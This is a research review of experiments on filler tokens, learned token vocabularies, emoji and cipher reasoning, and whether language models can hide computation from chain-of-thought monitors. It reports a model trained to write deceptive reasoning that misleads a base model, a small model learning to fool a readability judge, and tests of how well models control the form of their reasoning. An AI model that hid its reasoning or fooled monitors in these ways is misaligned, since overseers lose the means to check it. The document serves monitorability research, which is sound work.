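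The choice of tokens seems to matter. When the researchers shuffled the new tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about where the model had started, and when they cut the row off after 32 tokens, it fell to 84.6%. Accuracy also tended to rise with the size of the vocabulary, up to about 64 tokens. With a vocabulary of one, the row is plain filler, so this trend suggests that the variety is useful. The shuffling test is weaker evidence, because an unfamiliar order can hurt performance even when the tokens carry no information, as scrambled letters did in experiments by Brauer and colleagues.

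If the tokens carry content, they are encoded reasoning rather than filler. Each token can then hold up to 6 bits, and the sequence adds serial depth, which dots do not. Nobody has yet worked out what individual tokens stand for. The IBM team found only that the model uses a few of them very often and most of them rarely, as people do with words.

### Training Qwen3-235B to use filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried to train a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to make better use of filler. Before training, filler helped the model only on some tasks and with some kinds of tokens. They trained it to multiply four-digit numbers and to evaluate expressions with five to seven operations. The model could choose its own type of filler, such as counting, random numbers or animal names, and the prompt included ten solved examples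 that used different types. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the updates applied directly only to the answer tokens, so training could change the model's choice of filler only as a side effect.

The model still developed strong preferences. In multiplication, it settled on colours, fruits and NATO alphabet words (alpha, bravo, charlie) after about 30 training steps. On the longer expressions, its preferences kept shifting. It also produced types of its own, including lists of cities and shapes.

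The preferences brought little benefit. During training on multiplication, filler raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right by about one point compared with no filler, and it hardly changed the accuracy of a single attempt. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model uses the filler to explore several candidate answers at once, but they have no direct evidence for this. More varied guessing would produce the same pattern.

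To see whether filler helped the trained model, they tested it on 10,000 multiplication problems. It got 73.6% right with random numbers supplied as filler, 73.3% with random numbers it wrote itself, and 73.2% with no filler. These differences could easily be due to chance. Training did make the model better at multiplying without written steps, since its accuracy without filler or solved examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. The NATO words, which had raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training, now lowered it by 1.7. A preference for some type of filler is therefore poor evidence that the filler helps.

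Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate given outputs, did no better. Baherwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, which does gain from filler, produce filler and answers for arithmetic problems, and trained Qwen3-235B on these. They varied the type of filler, the choice of problems, and whether the model had to imitate the whole output or only the answer. Each time, Qwen3-235B improved at the task and learned to reproduce the filler, but did equally well without it. They consider this unsurprising because Claude's useful computation happens in its internal states, and a count from 1 to 100 looks the same whether or not anything useful happened during it.

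They also checked whether reinforcement learning would lead the model to hide reasoning inside ordinary text. The model received two school mathematics problems and wrote reasoning for each, but its reward depended on the answer to the second. A monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4o, lowered the reward when the reasoning for the first problem contained anything about the second. The model then wrote almost nothing of substance for the first problem and still got 96.5% of the second ones right. Replacing the first problem's text with a single random token made no difference, so that text held no hidden reasoning. When the reward instead favoured making the second problem's text a smaller share of the total, the model padded the first problem's text.

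The only reward that produced anything like a private signal favoured correct answers that a base model could not recover from the same chain of thought. The model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and continue with false reasoning to a wrong conclusion. It then gave the early answer as its final one, while the base model followed the false reasoning to the wrong answer. The text was deceptive, but a person who knew the trick could still find the right answer in it.

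### Why the new vocabulary worked better

IBM's better result most likely comes from the warm-up, which trains the model to put something useful at the new tokens. *Thinking Without Words* contains direct evidence for this. When the researchers skipped the warm-up and began with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the untrained model. Fine-tuning with pause tokens gave only 78.6%. Rewarding the final answer was not enough there either. Pfau and colleagues' dots-only runs failed in the same way, and London and Kanade's small models needed extra signals at the intermediate positions.

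The IBM team's reinforcement learning also acted on the new tokens, so a sequence of them that led to a good answer became more likely. The filler in the Qwen3-235B experiments received no such direct training signal. The freedom to choose tokens cannot fully explain the difference, because Qwen3-235B could write any random numbers and gained nothing from them. The amount of training may also have mattered. Going by the published settings, Qwen3-235B made roughly 117,000 attempts in its 114 training steps, while the IBM models made about a million after a warm-up on 600,000 examples.

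The two results may also conflict less than they seem. Baherwani and colleagues tested the same trained model with and without filler, and the whole improvement remained without it. The IBM team mostly compared models with different training, and their cut-off test always left at least 32 tokens. Some of the rise from 82.4% to 90.8% may therefore come from the model getting better at answering in general, as it did in Qwen3-235B. Testing the trained IBM model with none of the new tokens would show how much.

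The two teams also disagree about what the method means for oversight. The IBM researchers suggest that a short, separate row of tokens could give monitorability researchers something new to analyse. Baherwani and colleagues think this kind of reasoning would make chain-of-thought monitoring useless, and expect developers to pursue it anyway because it takes little compute. Neither team tested a monitor on this kind of reasoning.

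These experiments don't explain how Claude Opus 4.5 came to benefit from filler tokens, since nobody is known to have trained it to use them. Pfau and colleagues thought that models needed parallel worked solutions in their training data to learn this. Ordinary training data may contain more of these solutions than they expected, or large models may need fewer of them.

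## Filler tokens in existing models and their effect on accuracy

Several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, solve more problems when filler tokens come between the question and the answer, although nobody is known to have trained them to use filler. The gains are often around 5 to 10 percentage points, much smaller than the gains from written reasoning. They vary with the model, the task and the filler, and some published results seem to contradict each other.

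### Null results in 2023

Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with rows of dots of many lengths, up to the length of the longest chain of thought the model had written for the question. No length raised accuracy, and long rows lowered it slightly on two of the eight question sets. Most of the sets left little room for improvement, since written reasoning itself changed accuracy by less than 5 points on seven of them. On the eighth, algebra word problems, written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, but dots had no effect.

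Less formal tests in the same year had models write the filler themselves, such as by reciting the alphabet or counting to 20. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number. GPT-4's accuracy rose by about 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but did not clearly improve on three other mathematical tasks. At the time it was reasonable to conclude that models could rarely use filler without special training.

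### Opus 4.5 on two sets of problems

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organization Redwood Research tried again with newer models and two new sets of problems. The first set contains 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 from the American middle-school contest MATHCOUNTS and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. A typical problem asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (105). The second set is computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), which equals 2,034 (the double slash means "divide and round down").

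Greenblatt assembled the competition set because Opus 4.5 appeared to have memorized the answers to better-known collections. It immediately answered 80 to 90% of their problems correctly and did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones. On the new set, its success rate falls as the problems get harder.

Each prompt contained ten solved problems in the same format as the test problem. The filler was a count from 1 to some number, placed directly after the problem. Greenblatt also started Claude's response with "Answer:" so that the model would continue with the numerical answer instead of an explanation. The table shows Opus 4.5's accuracy as the count gets longer.

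| Filler | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Count to 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| Count to 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Count to 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Count to 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| Count to 3,000 | 50.2% | not tested |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 30 numbers, and very long counts start to lower accuracy again.

A gain of 6 points on 907 problems is modest, but it is very unlikely to be luck. Greenblatt compared the model's results on each problem with and without filler, so differences in difficulty between problems cancel out. By this test, the probability of getting a difference as large as the one between no filler and a count to 300 by chance is less than one in a million.

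Other kinds of filler worked about as well as counting for this model. On the competition problems, accuracy was 50% with a row of ellipses and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum", a mock Latin placeholder text. Repeating the problem also worked about as well as filler. Accuracy reached 51.2% with five copies of each competition problem and 59.8% with ten copies of each arithmetic problem.

With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, far above all these figures. Filler tokens close about an eighth of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing.

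### Is it the filler or the prompt?

The prompt told Opus 4.5 that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", and a reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that this wording might signal that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this, again on the competition problems, by changing the wording and the filler separately.

| Announcement in the prompt | Filler | Accuracy |
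|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.2% |
| "Filler tokens" to give extra space | None | 45.8% |
| None | Count to 300 | 50.4% |
| "Distractor tokens" | Count to 300 | 51.1% |
| "Filler tokens" to give extra space | Count to 300 | 51.1% |

Filler brings nearly the whole gain even when the prompt doesn't announce it, and announcing filler without including it has almost no effect. Greenblatt ran this control only on Opus 4.5, but Baherwani and colleagues also found that removing the announcement made no difference for the same model on multiplication.

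A second control put the filler, the word "pause" repeated, before the question, where its tokens can contain no information from the question. On four-digit multiplication, Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% without filler, 73.4% with filler before the question and 80.7% with filler after it. On multi-step arithmetic, the three scores were 45.8%, 44.2% and 52.5%. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler before the question in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. If filler worked only by making the prompt look unusual, its position should matter much less.

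Given these controls, extra computation on the question best explains the gain in Opus 4.5, though not every gain in every model. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. The filler still improved accuracy, so the model cannot have been using those tokens to process the question.

Repeating the question is harder to interpret than filler because it adds more than extra positions. When a model processes the first copy, it can't use later words to interpret earlier ones, but in the second copy it can use the whole question at every word. Greenblatt also tested repeats on sums of two facts, such as an element's atomic number plus a composer's age at death. With no solved examples in the prompt, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7%. Adding ten solved examples to the five copies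 raised it only to 85.7%. On this task, at least, repeats seem to provide much the same benefit as solved examples, though it is unclear what that benefit is.

### Which models benefit

Greenblatt ran a smaller comparison on many more models, with one amount of filler and one number of repeats for each set of problems. These settings had worked well for Claude models. The table shows some of the results, with the uplift in percentage points.

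| Model | Competition: immediate answer | Uplift, filler | Uplift, repeats | Arithmetic: immediate answer | Uplift, filler | Uplift, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | +5.8 | +6.0 | 46.8% | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47% | +7.2 | +6.6 | 53.2% | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | +6.7 | +7.5 | 43.2% | +13.6 | +17.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | +1.1 | +4.2 | 16.2% | −1.2 | −0.7 |
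| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | +2.2 | +1.6 | 16.7% | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | +2.1 | +4.0 | 25.0% | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | +0.3 | +1.1 | 12.5% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | +0.3 | −0.1 | 10.5% | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The large Claude and Gemini models benefit most, apart from Gemini 3 Pro's drop on arithmetic with filler. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B improve with repeats on at least one set but gain little or nothing from filler. Differences of a point or two in this table could easily be noise. GPT-4, the exception in 2023, did not benefit.

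Repeats already helped Claude Opus 3, an early 2024 model, but only slightly, raising its accuracy on the competition problems from 19.2% to 21.9%. The evidence is much clearer for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which rose from 20.9% to 26.1%. GPT-4o started at almost the same level, 19.2%, but did not improve. Haiku 4.5 started higher and did not improve either. So a model's accuracy without filler only loosely predicts whether filler will help.

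To compare models of different strength, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how many minutes each problem would take a strong high-school student, then used those estimates to work out how long a problem each model could typically solve without written reasoning. Models that benefit from repeats at all can solve problems that take about 1.3 times as long. Filler gives the best models the same gain and weaker models less. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the gain is modest, fairly constant and doesn't grow quickly as models improve.

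### Thirteen models and two kinds of calculation

Seven months later, Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with a count from 1 to 100 as filler. They used 1,000 arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers, again with ten solved examples. They placed the filler in the model's turn, after the question, whereas Greenblatt had put it in the user's message. The table gives the accuracy of nine of the models.

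| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
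| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic are almost the same as Greenblatt's, although the problems and the position of the filler were different. This is the best-replicated result in the field. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, improved on multiplication but not on arithmetic.

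The asterisks mark three models whose scores need more caution, because their developers do not let users write the beginning of the response. With Opus 4.5, Baherwani and colleagues could begin the response with "Answer:", and the model had to continue from there. Without this, a model may ignore the instruction and reason in words. The researchers wanted to measure accuracy without written reasoning, so they discarded such responses. But models tend to reason when a problem is hard, so the remaining responses come disproportionately from easy problems, which inflates the measured accuracy.

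Discarding responses that contain reasoning can raise measured accuracy considerably. When Opus 4.5 had to write the count itself, it reasoned in words in about 60% of its outputs, and 67.4% of the remaining answers were correct. In two configurations that almost eliminated the reasoning, it scored 58.3% and 57.0%, so discarding responses had added about 10 points. Opus 4.6 reasoned in roughly 90% of its outputs when asked to count, which left only about one answer in ten to score. Its 30-point gain on arithmetic, the largest in the table, probably comes mostly from this selection. Filler may also help Opus 4.6, as it does Opus 4.5, but the size of that benefit can't be determined from this experiment.

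GPT-5.5 got nearly everything right without filler, so these tasks are too easy to show whether filler helps it. GPT-5.2, an earlier model in the same series, scored only 23% on arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning in its settings, but outside researchers cannot verify what happens on the company's servers before the model answers. If the setting works as described, GPT-5.5 can do five to seven arithmetic operations in its internal states almost without error, which matters more for oversight than any gain from filler in this table. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and a useful test of filler on models at this level will need harder problems.

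### The kind of filler and the number of examples

Baherwani and colleagues also compared 17 kinds of filler, including counting, Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states, the word "pause" and random strings. Nearly all of them improved Opus 4.5's accuracy on both tasks, and none lowered it. Random strings helped on arithmetic but not on multiplication.

For Qwen3-235B, the effect depended much more on the task and the kind of filler. No filler improved its accuracy on arithmetic, which was already low without filler. On a third task, counting how many variables a short piece of computer code assigns, all 17 kinds of filler helped, though this task was too easy for most other models to allow a comparison. On multiplication, the effect varied by filler, and the ranking reversed with the number of solved examples in the prompt. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy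 the most with no examples, but were among the best fillers with five or ten.

Averaged over all 17 kinds, 100 filler tokens raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication by 0.9 points with no examples, 1.6 with two, 0.8 with ten and 0.1 with twenty. With no examples, the individual kinds differed so much that the average means little. A researcher who tried only one kind of filler with one prompt could have found a gain, a loss or no effect. The null result for Qwen3-235B in the table above comes from one such combination, counting with ten examples. With so many combinations, a few will also show gains by chance, so Baherwani and colleagues put more weight on effects that recur across settings than on any single comparison.

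Qwen3.5-397B, a newer model in the same family, was affected most. On multiplication with ten examples it scored 90.6% without filler, and close to 0% after animal names, fruits, colours or the NATO alphabet. Accuracy fell because these words led the model to abandon the short answer format and produce very long outputs, which counted as wrong, not because it had become worse at multiplying. Even a mixture of one quarter animal names and three quarters Fibonacci numbers caused this, while pure Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points. A sharp drop in such an experiment can therefore come from a change of format alone.

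### Recalling facts and solving equations

Brauer and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions that, unlike plain arithmetic problems, required the model to recall a fact first. On questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" (35 + 93 = 128), DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 or more filler tokens. Other questions asked for one letter of a name that the model had to recall, such as the final letter of Haryana's capital, Chandigarh. On these, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%, and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%.

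Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on sums of two atomic numbers only slightly, from 21% to 24%, but it changed more answers than that gain suggests. With counting as filler, 135 of the 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, while many others went from right to wrong. Filler evidently changes the computation on many questions but doesn't reliably improve it.

Filler had by far its largest effect on systems of equations. A prompt might state that bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, along with some irrelevant variables, and then ask for 2cad − 29. The model has to find the right variables, work out that cad is 79, and arrive at 129. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these problems when it answered immediately and 61% with the best amount of filler, and every amount the researchers tried clearly improved its accuracy. Kimi K2 went from 18% to 36% on a slightly easier version. Filler doesn't help every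 large model on every task. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on the questions about letters but did not improve on addition.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) goes further and makes each fact depend on the one before. One question asks for the motto of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. The model has to recall that selenium is element 34, that Kansas was the 34th state, and what the motto of Kansas is, then answer with only the motto. Questions with two such steps are easier. Greenblatt designed the set so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%, and excluded links so familiar that they hardly count as a step.

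With a count to 300 as filler, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions and from 5% to 7% on three-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. On four-step questions, every model stayed close to chance.

These steps have to happen in order, and filler adds almost no serial depth. Large gains are still possible because three recalled facts evidently fit into the layers of the best models some of the time, and parallel work at the extra positions may save layers. The failure on four steps is consistent with a limit on depth, but four-step questions also give the model one more chance to recall a fact incorrectly.

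### Filler that the model writes itself

In nearly all these experiments the researchers supplied the filler. Two teams also had models write it, and the results were about as good.

| Model and task | No filler | Supplied filler | Self-written filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, multiplication | 71.8% | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 45.8% | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, systems of equations | 29–31% | 46% | 45.8% |

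The first two rows come from Baherwani and colleagues, who used the word "pause" as filler. The third comes from Brauer and colleagues, where the self-written filler was a count to 25. Differences of about a point are too small to show that one method is better. In theory, we would expect little difference, because a fixed string carries no information, whoever writes it.

The models do differ in how often they follow the format. Kimi K2.5 followed it in only 71% of its attempts, and mostly failed by answering too soon. When the prompt asked Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to write a count and then answer without reasoning, both reasoned in readable words in most of their outputs. This visible reasoning is mildly reassuring, although the tests gave the models no incentive to hide anything.

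### Why Gemini 3 Pro fell on arithmetic

Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, a highly significant drop, although filler improved its scores on competition problems and chains of facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by almost 14 points on the same arithmetic with the same filler, and Gemini 3 Flash improved by almost 11 in the tests by Baherwani and colleagues. These gains are evidence against the explanation that counting interferes with calculation because both involve numbers. Gemini 3 Pro can also make good use of extra tokens on this task, since ten copies of the problem raised its score to 68.3%.

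The response format is a more likely cause. Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so in the work on chains of facts, Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the answer, gave twenty solved examples instead of ten to discourage reasoning, and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. Some combinations of filler and repeats made the Gemini models reason much more often. If Greenblatt scored the arithmetic test in the same way, a lower score may only mean that the filler prompted more reasoning. If filler would otherwise have raised accuracy to about 65%, in line with the other Gemini models, a score of 31.8% would mean that the model reasoned, or otherwise broke the format, on about half of the problems. That is plausible given how often Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so, but Greenblatt does not report the rate for this test.

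The same weakness affects Gemini's gains. Greenblatt also asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. On similar questions, however, the model very often gave invalid responses without filler, so part of this gain may come from filler helping the model follow the required format. That could also explain part of the rise from 18% to 34% on three-step questions.

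The model may also have sometimes reasoned without the reasoning appearing in the response. Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a bit under 10%, partly because the model still failed on four-step questions, which reasoning would have made easy. Opus 4 provides cleaner evidence because users can switch off its reasoning, and it nearly doubled its score on two-step questions.

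### Why DeepSeek V3 gained on equations but not on arithmetic

Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy by 30 points on systems of equations in Brauer and colleagues' experiment, but by an insignificant 1.3 points on arithmetic in Greenblatt's. Brauer and colleagues used five solved examples in the prompt and tried several amounts of filler, while Greenblatt used ten examples and tried only one amount on this model. Neither difference looks large enough to explain the gap, since every amount of filler helped on the equations.

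The task probably matters more. DeepSeek V3.2, a later version, gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic when Baherwani and colleagues tested it with the same filler and number of examples. Kimi K2.5 showed the same pattern in their tests, but gained about 15 points on equations when Brauer and colleagues tested it. Three models from two developers seem to benefit on some calculations but not on long arithmetic expressions.

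Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler helps only if a model already has some ability at the task. This fits Qwen3.5-397B, which solved about 1% of the arithmetic problems in one set-up and got no help from any filler. But it doesn't explain why DeepSeek V3.2 gained nothing from filler while Sonnet 4.5 gained almost 9 points, since DeepSeek solved 34.5% without filler, slightly more than Sonnet.

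The order in which information arrives may also affect how much filler helps. In a long expression, a model can work out each bracket as soon as it closes, so it can do much of the calculation before the expression ends. In a system of equations, the prompt specifies which variable to find only at the end, and a multiplication can't begin until the second number appears. In these cases, filler provides extra positions for computation when the model has all the information it needs but would otherwise have to start answering. The disguised lists on which Pfau and colleagues trained their small model also had the decisive information in the last token. This explanation is untested, and it can't be complete, because Claude models gain more from filler on long expressions than on multiplication. A simple test would be to move the question about the variable to the start of the prompt. If the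 order matters, DeepSeek V3 should then do better without filler and gain less from it.

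## Reasoning in emojis and other restricted symbols

Emojis that a model picks itself can carry information about the question, unlike a fixed row of dots. There is little direct evidence about whether models use emojis this way: one demonstration on social media and one week-long project. Larger studies of ciphers and formatting instructions help to interpret both.

### Gemini in kaomoji

In May 2025, a Twitter user called latentmoss found that Gemini 2.5, a reasoning model from Google, would think on request in kaomoji, which are small faces built from punctuation marks and letters, such as (^_^). Long (2025), in *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique?*, reported this and tried similar requests on Claude. When Long told Claude to think in Spanish, it added two numbers in Spanish. Long then asked for the value of 9 − (4 × (2 + 3 − 6 ÷ 2) + 1) × 3 and told Claude to think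 only about cute animals. Claude began with animal facts but then solved the problem step by step. When Long limited it to a single animal fact, Claude wrote no mathematics and answered −32 instead of the correct −18.

Readers of the post doubted whether the displayed reasoning was Gemini's original chain of thought. Some companies show users a summary instead. One commenter at first believed that Gemini displayed the original, but after reading more examples had a strong impression that it displayed summaries. If the commenter is right, the kaomoji may come from the summary, and Gemini may have reasoned in ordinary words.

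Long tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model that runs on a home computer and shows its whole chain of thought. When told to add 98,624 and 32,561 while thinking in Spanish, the model followed the instruction only partly. It planned and did the addition in English, repeated the addition in Spanish, then went back to English to check the result.

Even if Gemini's kaomoji were genuine, the demonstration didn't test whether they helped. Testing that would require comparing the answers Gemini gives after writing kaomoji with those it gives immediately, across many problems.

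### School problems in emojis

A team on a training course for AI safety researchers made this comparison in a one-week project, written up in 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They first instructed the model to reason only in emojis. The model could still slip in a word or a sum, and a few such slips might account for any gain in accuracy, so the team also ran a version that prevented them by letting the model pick only emojis.

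In both versions, the model solved more problems than when it answered immediately. Blocking the other tokens made almost no difference, so the occasional stray words did not explain the improvement.

The team had to discard some responses because they could not tell where the reasoning stopped and the answer began. They report the gain over answering immediately using the unfiltered results, which is safer because dropping responses can inflate accuracy, as it probably did for Opus 4.6 in the filler experiments. The experiment still covers only one small model and one set of problems, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

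Suppose a problem asks how many apples are left when Tom has five and eats two. A model could write five apple emojis, a minus sign and two more apples, which a reader could follow, or it could write a row of stars and party hats. If the model were translating its reasoning into emojis and then using the translation, many chains should look like the apples, and those chains should lead to correct answers more often than chains of unrelated emojis. The team found little sign of either pattern. A few transcripts looked meaningful, but the team had picked them by hand.

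They conclude that the emojis mostly gave the model extra room for computation, but that finding permitted symbols competed with solving the problem. On this view, almost any row of characters is better than none, but an unusual format is worse than ordinary words.

The comparison of transcripts is good evidence against an emoji language that people could read. It is weaker evidence against a private code, because reasoning in such a code would also look like meaningless emojis, such as party hats. A private code is still unlikely here because nobody had trained this model to develop one.

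The evidence that the emojis give the model extra room to compute is weaker than the evidence that they aren't a language. The team cites the gains from filler tokens and repeated questions in recent models, and partly reproduced the second effect. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better on two sets of questions when the prompt contained the question several times. But those tokens were in the prompt, whereas Qwen2.5-7B generated its emojis. A bigger problem is that the clear gains from filler in models without special training come from much larger models. Even Qwen3-235B, with over thirty times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, gained little on calculations. It would be surprising if the smaller model made better use of meaningless tokens.

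The team offers an alternative explanation, that a model may do better when told to reason than when told to answer at once, whatever it writes in between. They did not separate the two explanations, which would require replacing the emojis with dots, or with nothing, while keeping the instruction to reason.

### Rhymes, short words and numbers

The same team had first tried milder restrictions on two frontier models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They told the models to reason in rhyme, in short words, with a small vocabulary or only in numbers. They deleted any text that broke the rule and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. This method is crude because the model has to continue from a chain with gaps, but the alternative was to fail a whole chain for one forbidden word.

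Restricted reasoning again beat answering immediately, except on questions that take several steps, where reasoning in numbers alone appeared no better than not reasoning. The models often confused their reasoning with their answer and gave a number from an intermediate step. This is also weak evidence against the idea that any characters will do. Numbers provide as much room as rhymes, but on these questions they carry less of what the model needs and apparently interfere with the answer.

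The two models also differed widely in how well they coped with the restrictions, and the team could not say why.

### Training a model to think in emojis

Training might produce an emoji language in a model that doesn't already have one. The team tried reinforcement learning rather than having the model imitate examples, because it leaves the model free to invent its own code. They first wanted to train an OpenAI model, but OpenAI's systems flagged the requests as a safety concern, so they went back to Qwen2.5-7B. They also switched to easier problems, since a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. Correct answers received a larger reward when emojis made up a larger share of the reasoning.

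The researchers had hoped the model would represent five apples with five apple emojis. Instead, it learned to repeat the emojis from the example in its prompt, in long rows unrelated to the problem. They thought the emojis had become another obstacle to solving it.

The reward largely explains this. It gave credit for emojis and for correct answers, but not specifically for emojis that helped the model reach those answers. The model can earn the full emoji share immediately by copying the example, and it can often solve easy problems without any help from the text. A code would bring extra reward only once the model had invented it and could understand it. Training on the final answer alone had also failed to teach models to use dots or new tokens. A longer run, harder problems or a larger model might produce a different result.

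The team then rewarded the same model for keeping its reasoning short, which is closer to what developers do to save money. The model soon learned to shorten the names in the problems to single letters, using another letter or symbol when two people shared an initial. It also abbreviated on a different set of questions about general knowledge. Anyone reading the reasoning can work out this shorthand. The team doubts that rewarding short reasoning is enough to produce a real code, and expects one sooner where training penalizes what the reasoning contains.

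*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a separate experiment that applied something close to that second kind of pressure. The experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and rewarded it for reasoning that another model judged hard to read. The small model found ways to fool a simple judge before it learned to reason illegibly. With a stronger judge, it never produced reasoning that was both unreadable and effective, even after ten times as much training as it had needed to fool the simple one. The write-up suggests that small models may not have learned English deeply enough to find ways of compressing it, and that better incentives or much more training could change the result. Both experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence of what a frontier model would do under the same pressure.

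### Ciphers

Emojis have no agreed grammar for arithmetic, so a model that fails to reason in them may just lack a way to express the steps. Ciphers avoid this problem because any English sentence can be written exactly in them. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) trained and prompted up to ten models to reason in each of 28 ciphers. They found that accuracy on mathematics problems can fall considerably when models reason in cipher.

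The models could often translate the same ciphers into English accurately, so they understood the text even though they could not reason in it. They did better with ciphers that are common in pretraining text, and extra training in a cipher improved their reasoning only slowly. Emojis are common on the internet, but worked solutions in emojis are not, and this evidence suggests that a model would need familiarity with such solutions to reason in emojis.

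In a summary of the work, Guo compares reasoning in cipher with answering immediately. Only very simple ciphers improved the models' results. With ciphers of medium difficulty, the models did no better than when they answered immediately.

| Restriction on the reasoning | Models | Compared with the immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme, short words, small vocabulary | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Better |
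| Numbers only, on questions with several steps | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | About the same |
| Emojis, by instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | Better |
| Emojis, with all other tokens blocked | Qwen2.5-7B | Better, by about as much |
| Very simple ciphers | Several | Better |
| Ciphers of medium difficulty | Several | About the same |

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost any row of characters helps. A chain of thought in cipher gives the model plenty of extra room for computation, so if that were enough, the medium ciphers should have helped too. Perhaps writing a cipher correctly uses up that extra computation, while repeating emojis takes almost none. That would fit the emoji team's idea that following the format competes with solving the problem. But the two projects used different models and problems, which could also explain the contrast. Guo notes that the experiments do not rule out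 some other encoding that suits language models better.

### How far models control the form of their reasoning

To hide its reasoning from a monitor, a model would have to deliberately change the form of that reasoning while still solving the problem. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how well 13 reasoning models could change the form of their reasoning when instructed to. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks from five established tests, which covered science, general knowledge, programming and the use of software tools. Each task combined a problem with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lower case, avoid certain words that matter to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. None of the instructions that OpenAI describes requires emojis.

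The score, which is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction, ranged from 0.1% for the worst model to 15.4% for the best. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding did not cause the low scores.

OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more control in two families of open models, though the advantage levelled off among the largest. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced control, and one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, lost more than nine tenths of its score during training on mathematics. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) similarly found that models trained to reason often follow users' instructions less well, especially in long responses. Simple remedies restored some of this ability but made the reasoning worse.

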